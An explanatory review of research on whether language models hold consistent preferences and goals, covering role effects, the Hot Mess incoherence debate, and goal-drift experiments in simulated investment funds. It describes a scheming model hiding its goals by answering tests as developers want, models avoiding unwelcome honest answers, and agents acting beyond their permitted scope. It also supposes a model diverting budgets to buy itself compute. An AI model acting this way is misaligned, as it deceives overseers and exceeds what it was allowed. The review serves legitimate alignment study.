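The same network can have very different preferences in different roles. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a student on a budget, and price alone perfectly predicted its choices. Its preferences were nearly ideally consistent, but that consistency came from the role.

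Changing a model's role can also change its answers when it arguably shouldn't. Khan and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of cover letters that differed in the cultural values they expressed, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Whether the model answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of the six dimensions (effect sizes 0.29 to 0.37). Asking it to explain its reasoning before rating the letters also changed the results on three dimensions (effect sizes 0.28 to 0.77). Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an applicant and an employer want different things from a letter, and reasoning can correct a hasty answer. Even so, a preference measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

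Translation seems to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues questioned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and found that the resulting utilities were strongly correlated across languages. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) tested how well models represent the values of different countries. The models' answers for all the countries were close together and near the middle of most scales, though using a country's own language usually brought the answers closer to its real values. A model could therefore look consistent across languages partly because it gives similar, moderate answers in all of them.

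*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out a test of whether a model ranks seven moral principles in one fixed order when it judges which of two violations is worse. The weaker standard requires its judgements on every pair of principles to match the order at least half the time, and the stronger one requires at least 90 percent. If the model judged dishonesty worse than disloyalty 60 percent of the time, that pair could meet the first standard but not the second. A model that fails the test isn't necessarily confused. Someone may reasonably think that a serious lie is worse than a minor disloyalty and that a serious disloyalty is worse than a minor lie.

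### From choices to actions

Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their choices in concrete scenarios. How well the two match depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a much closer match when models could give neutral answers about their general values but still had to choose in the scenarios. When they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many of them consistently were, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

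A choice in an imagined scenario still has no consequences for the model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made models carry out whichever task they picked. Each model chose one item from each of 900 pairs of questions to answer and 720 pairs of professional tasks. The preferences were strong, and a typical model chose its favourite type of question over its least favourite about 97 percent of the time. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, other things being equal, they would pick such a question only about 14 percent of the time.

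Wang, Lobanova and colleagues designed some questions to elicit the kind of text models write when they are free to write anything. Nearly every model liked these questions most, which the researchers call "leisure-seeking". The models might instead be choosing the prompts they can answer most readily, which would be a stable tendency but not a goal. The results are good evidence that models have consistent preferences between tasks, but they don't show that a model pursues the same final aim across different tasks.

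Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that fitted utilities predict more than a model's choices between "A" and "B". When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes such as lives saved in different countries and proposed policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told the models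 that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. In each pair, one entry was for an outcome the model ranked high and the other was for one it ranked low.

Excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. The models could have done better work, because entries written after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time against entries written without one. The promised outcomes did have some effect, since entries for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

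The experiment doesn't show that the models have no values. A conscientious worker doesn't let personal preferences affect the quality of the work. A surgeon who would favour the younger of two patients if forced to choose might still operate equally carefully on both. Developers also train models to do each task well whatever it is for. But a system with the goal of saving lives in a particular country would have had a reason to write a better essay when the prize would save lives there. The models made no measurable extra effort when the competition gave them a new way to bring about outcomes they had consistently ranked highly.

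## Random errors and lasting goals in more capable models

If a model doesn't work harder for the outcomes it ranks highest, its mistakes may not advance those outcomes either. A very capable system could fail by steadily pursuing something its developers didn't want, or by making a different, unrelated mistake each time. Researchers disagree about which kind of failure will matter more as systems improve.

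### The hot mess survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine themselves. When language models misbehave, the cause is usually some small detail of the prompt or the random seed, and almost never a clear goal that overrides the model's instructions.

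He tested the idea by asking colleagues who had worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, companies and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Coherence meant how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

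Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. The question they answered combined several senses of the word. He also suggested that people may understand fewer of a clever animal's actions, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so.

Even if the trend is real, a more capable agent may be more effective despite being less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein describes effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies half of them coherently has an effectiveness of 50, while one with 1,000 units that applies a fifth of them has an effectiveness of 200.

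### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced the rankings with measurements of how AI models fail. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the average result and the right one, and *variance* is the scatter of the results around their own average. If an archer aims at a mark at 0 and two arrows land at 1 and 3, their average position is 2, so the squared bias is 4. Each arrow is 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. The average squared distance from the mark is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

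Error-incoherence is then

error-incoherence = variance / error,

or 0.2 for the archer. It is 0 if a system always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no systematic part. For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

Hägele and colleagues estimated variance by keeping each model fixed and giving it the same task at least 30 times, so they were measuring run-to-run consistency. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured error as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. They defined the average answer as a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

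For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the next. The geometric mean across the two runs is 0.4 for each answer, which rescales to 0.5 so that the probabilities sum to 1. The bias term is therefore −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. The average error is (0.32 + 2.32)/2 = 1.32 bits, so the variance is the remaining 0.32 bits and error-incoherence is 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24.

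In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which can reason at length before answering. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general questions from MMLU, and questions about safety topics such as being switched off. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, which scores a repair by running tests on it. The work doesn't cover the much more capable models of 2026.

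### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning, or the number of actions, in all these settings. Harder questions take longer and leave more room for slips, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared different runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Long reasoning may still be a symptom of the incoherence instead of its cause, because a model that is unsure of its answer may keep thinking.

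Giving models larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to correct mistakes.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as models grew, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

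Averaging several answers to the same question, known as *ensembling*, reduces the random part of the error. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.0125 and error-incoherence from 50 to 20 percent. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. It can still draft several emails and choose one to send.

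### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote an optimiser that takes small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, and used it to generate 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step. They then started the trained networks from new points and fed each network's predictions back into it for 2,048 steps.

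Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps. If the same held for advanced AI, a system would be more likely to make mistakes while pursuing the right goal than to pursue a wrong goal competently.

However, variance means something different in this experiment. The networks always took their most probable step, so repeating a run from the same starting point would give the same path, and the variance must come from differences between starting points. In one dimension, a network might start at +10 and stop at +1, then start at −10 and stop at −1. Its average final position is exactly right, so the decomposition assigns all of its error to variance, even though it made the same mistake both times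 by stopping short. The experiment also gave every network the correct objective to copy, with no alternative such as CoinRun's right-hand wall that it could have learned to pursue instead.

### A larger share of a smaller error

A rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a system behaves more randomly. Suppose a new model makes a quarter as much error as an old one:

| | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
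|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| New model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

Error-incoherence has doubled, but the variance has halved. Anyone who used the new model would find it both more accurate and more repeatable.

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, complains mainly that the paper's measure of incoherence doesn't show how well a model performs. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely "incoherent" even though it was almost perfect in practice. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent. The post accepts that the paper could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length. But it considers the evidence on model size mixed at best, and objects to using it to predict how a superintelligence would fail. It also distinguishes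 bias caused by lack of ability from bias caused by having a different goal. The small networks in the optimiser experiment had a lot of bias from lack of ability, but nobody would call them misaligned.

One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The team had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run fit together. It later revised the paper and accompanying blog post, and now uses the term "error-incoherence".

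Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had written too hastily, but defended the paper. Two of its three comparisons of intelligence with incoherence, the survey and the optimiser experiment, showed a clear positive relationship, though these are the weakest guides to current language models. He considered the third comparison mixed. He thinks measured trends predict how future systems will behave better than thought experiments do. He added that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to directly influence how it divides into bias and variance. He would also much prefer a model with low bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would probably differ from one run to the next.

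Sohl-Dickstein and the critic disagree most sharply about a system that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein says that such a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. The critic answers that the bias would appear only once the system stopped hiding. During a test it would give the answers the developers wanted, and its few errors would be ordinary slips, which count as variance. The critic seems right about tests the system can recognise. On those tests, we should expect low bias from both an honest model and a careful schemer.

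A commenter on the post offered a better argument for the measure. If a system becomes very capable before its goals settle on the intended ones, it should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the right. Scattered failures would therefore be some evidence against this kind of misalignment. The commenter thought the paper's evidence on the question was extremely weak but still worth having. Another commenter noted that randomness can be the best policy, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a player who never varies will lose to anyone who notices.

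Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the difference between a model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded, and the difference between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was not significant in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate in a capable system trained on a badly chosen reward. Training can reduce variance and the first part of bias, but a model that learned to do well on the wrong reward would still have the second.

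### Recounting the errors

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds a further problem in the results on model size. In those tests, each answer was a single letter, so each run gave one option a probability of almost 1 and the others almost 0. The geometric mean of such answers puts nearly all its weight on the most common one. If p_m is the share of runs that gave the most common answer and p_q the share that gave the correct one, then approximately

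bias² = (p_m − p_q) × L and variance = (1 − p_m) × L,

where L is a large constant. When the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the bias term vanishes. A model that is right in 29 runs out of 30 then has an error-incoherence of about 1 on that question, and so does one that is right in 16.

Suppose a small model gives the wrong answer to a hard question in 60 percent of runs and the right answer in the rest. Its squared bias is 0.2L and its variance is 0.4L, so its error-incoherence is 67 percent. A larger model gives the right answer in 60 percent of runs and the same wrong answer in the rest. Its variance is still 0.4L but its bias is 0, so error-incoherence rises to 100 percent, even though the two models contradict themselves equally often.

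*An Investigation of Model Coherence* concludes that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with size. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with the Brier score, which uses squared differences and an ordinary average. This only partly resolves the problem, because in the same example the Brier version also rises, from 40 to 60 percent. The problem affects the comparison of long and short runs less, because those runs had similar accuracy and the main results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models came from asking for probabilities instead of letters. So the link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors is fairly well supported for 2025 models, but the link with model size is not.

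None of these measurements contradicts the finding that cycles in preferences become rarer in more capable models. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in physics. It could also give the same answer to a physics question every time and have no goals.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

A model that repeats a task starts afresh each time, so repetition doesn't test whether an agent keeps its goal from the first step of a long task to the last. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to tell the model to manage the fund's shares and pursue either higher profits or lower carbon emissions. At each step the model could buy and sell shares.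 It also received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, which favoured the other goal but never included an order to adopt it.

The drift score was the share of the budget that a model invested in suitable companies without such pressure, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. A drop from 80 percent to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was lower emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling a model that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

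Greater capability didn't prevent goal drift when the prompt was weak. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while their smaller counterparts scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The most effective messages appealed to values that developers train into assistants, for example with the claim that a change of strategy would help pension funds. So a model might drop the goal in its prompt partly because a trained value persisted. It may also have reasonably concluded that the fund's owners had changed their minds.

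In a harder test, the models had to raise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

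To find out why models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length. In most cases drift fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. The more of these random replies a model saw, the worse it did afterwards. The researchers infer that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. The rule "do what you did last time" is very short, and it fits a long first phase perfectly without including the goal.

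### Drift that newer models inherit

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, all kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with at most minor lapses. The researchers had made the prompt more explicit, which accounts for some of the improvement, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions.

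The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the right goal, and after a longer run with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Several of the others correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the old shares, so they only partly acted on the goal they had identified.

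In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but with extended reasoning it usually adopted the new goal. The experiment can't show whether the model kept pursuing profit because it had high goal persistence or because it was merely copying its earlier moves.

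Resistance to drift also varied from run to run. Menon and colleagues couldn't predict it from a test of how well a model obeyed a system prompt that a user contradicted. Qwen3-235B did better than most models on that test but often inherited drift. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of taking over another model's run depends heavily on the setting.

Later work still treats drift as unsolved. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to drift building up from steps that each look plausible. A check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has done most of its work, so the paper's method uses a second model, trained to watch for drift and correct it during the run.

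*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a cause that directly involves compression. To save space, an agent's software may replace the early part of a run with a summary, which can silently omit something important. For example, "tidy the database, but never touch the customer records" might become "tidy the database", which keeps the task but loses the limit on it. The survey also reports results from Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's memory was.

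### Long tasks and standing goals

These failures haven't stopped agents from completing much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. The May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks to test them.

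This is strong evidence that models can keep an aim through a long piece of work, because an agent that forgot what it was doing every hour would seldom finish a 16-hour task. One commenter on the Hot Mess critique argues that the question of whether capability brings coherence is moot, because AI companies explicitly want systems that stay coherent over long tasks and often measure progress by it. That is a good reason to expect models to get better at keeping a goal within a run.

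However, the time horizon doesn't measure run-to-run consistency. One model might always complete the same five tasks out of ten and fail the other five. Another might have an even chance on every task. Both complete half their tasks on average, but only the first is predictable. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the first model's error-incoherence is 0. For the second, the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25 on each task, so its error-incoherence is 50 percent.

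Success on a long task also doesn't show that a model has a goal of its own. The aim comes from the person who sets the task, and it can disappear when the run ends. As 1a3orn argued about drug design, the same model may work just as steadily for a rival in the next run. Training on long tasks rewards the model for sticking to whatever aim it is given, and carrying over an aim from the previous task would usually lower its score.

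An aim that lasts only as long as a task can still be dangerous. METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI's agents describes a case in which agents pursued an aim related to their assigned task far beyond their permitted scope. Better persistence within a run could make such cases worse, because an agent that seldom loses track of its task has more time to find ways around obstacles.

To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to look for something that stays the same when the task changes. They could ask a model to plan a campaign for a new dam in one run and a campaign against it in another. Planning both well would show only that the model was skilled and obedient. If it also used both budgets to buy itself computing time that neither campaign needed, that would be evidence of a goal that came from neither task.
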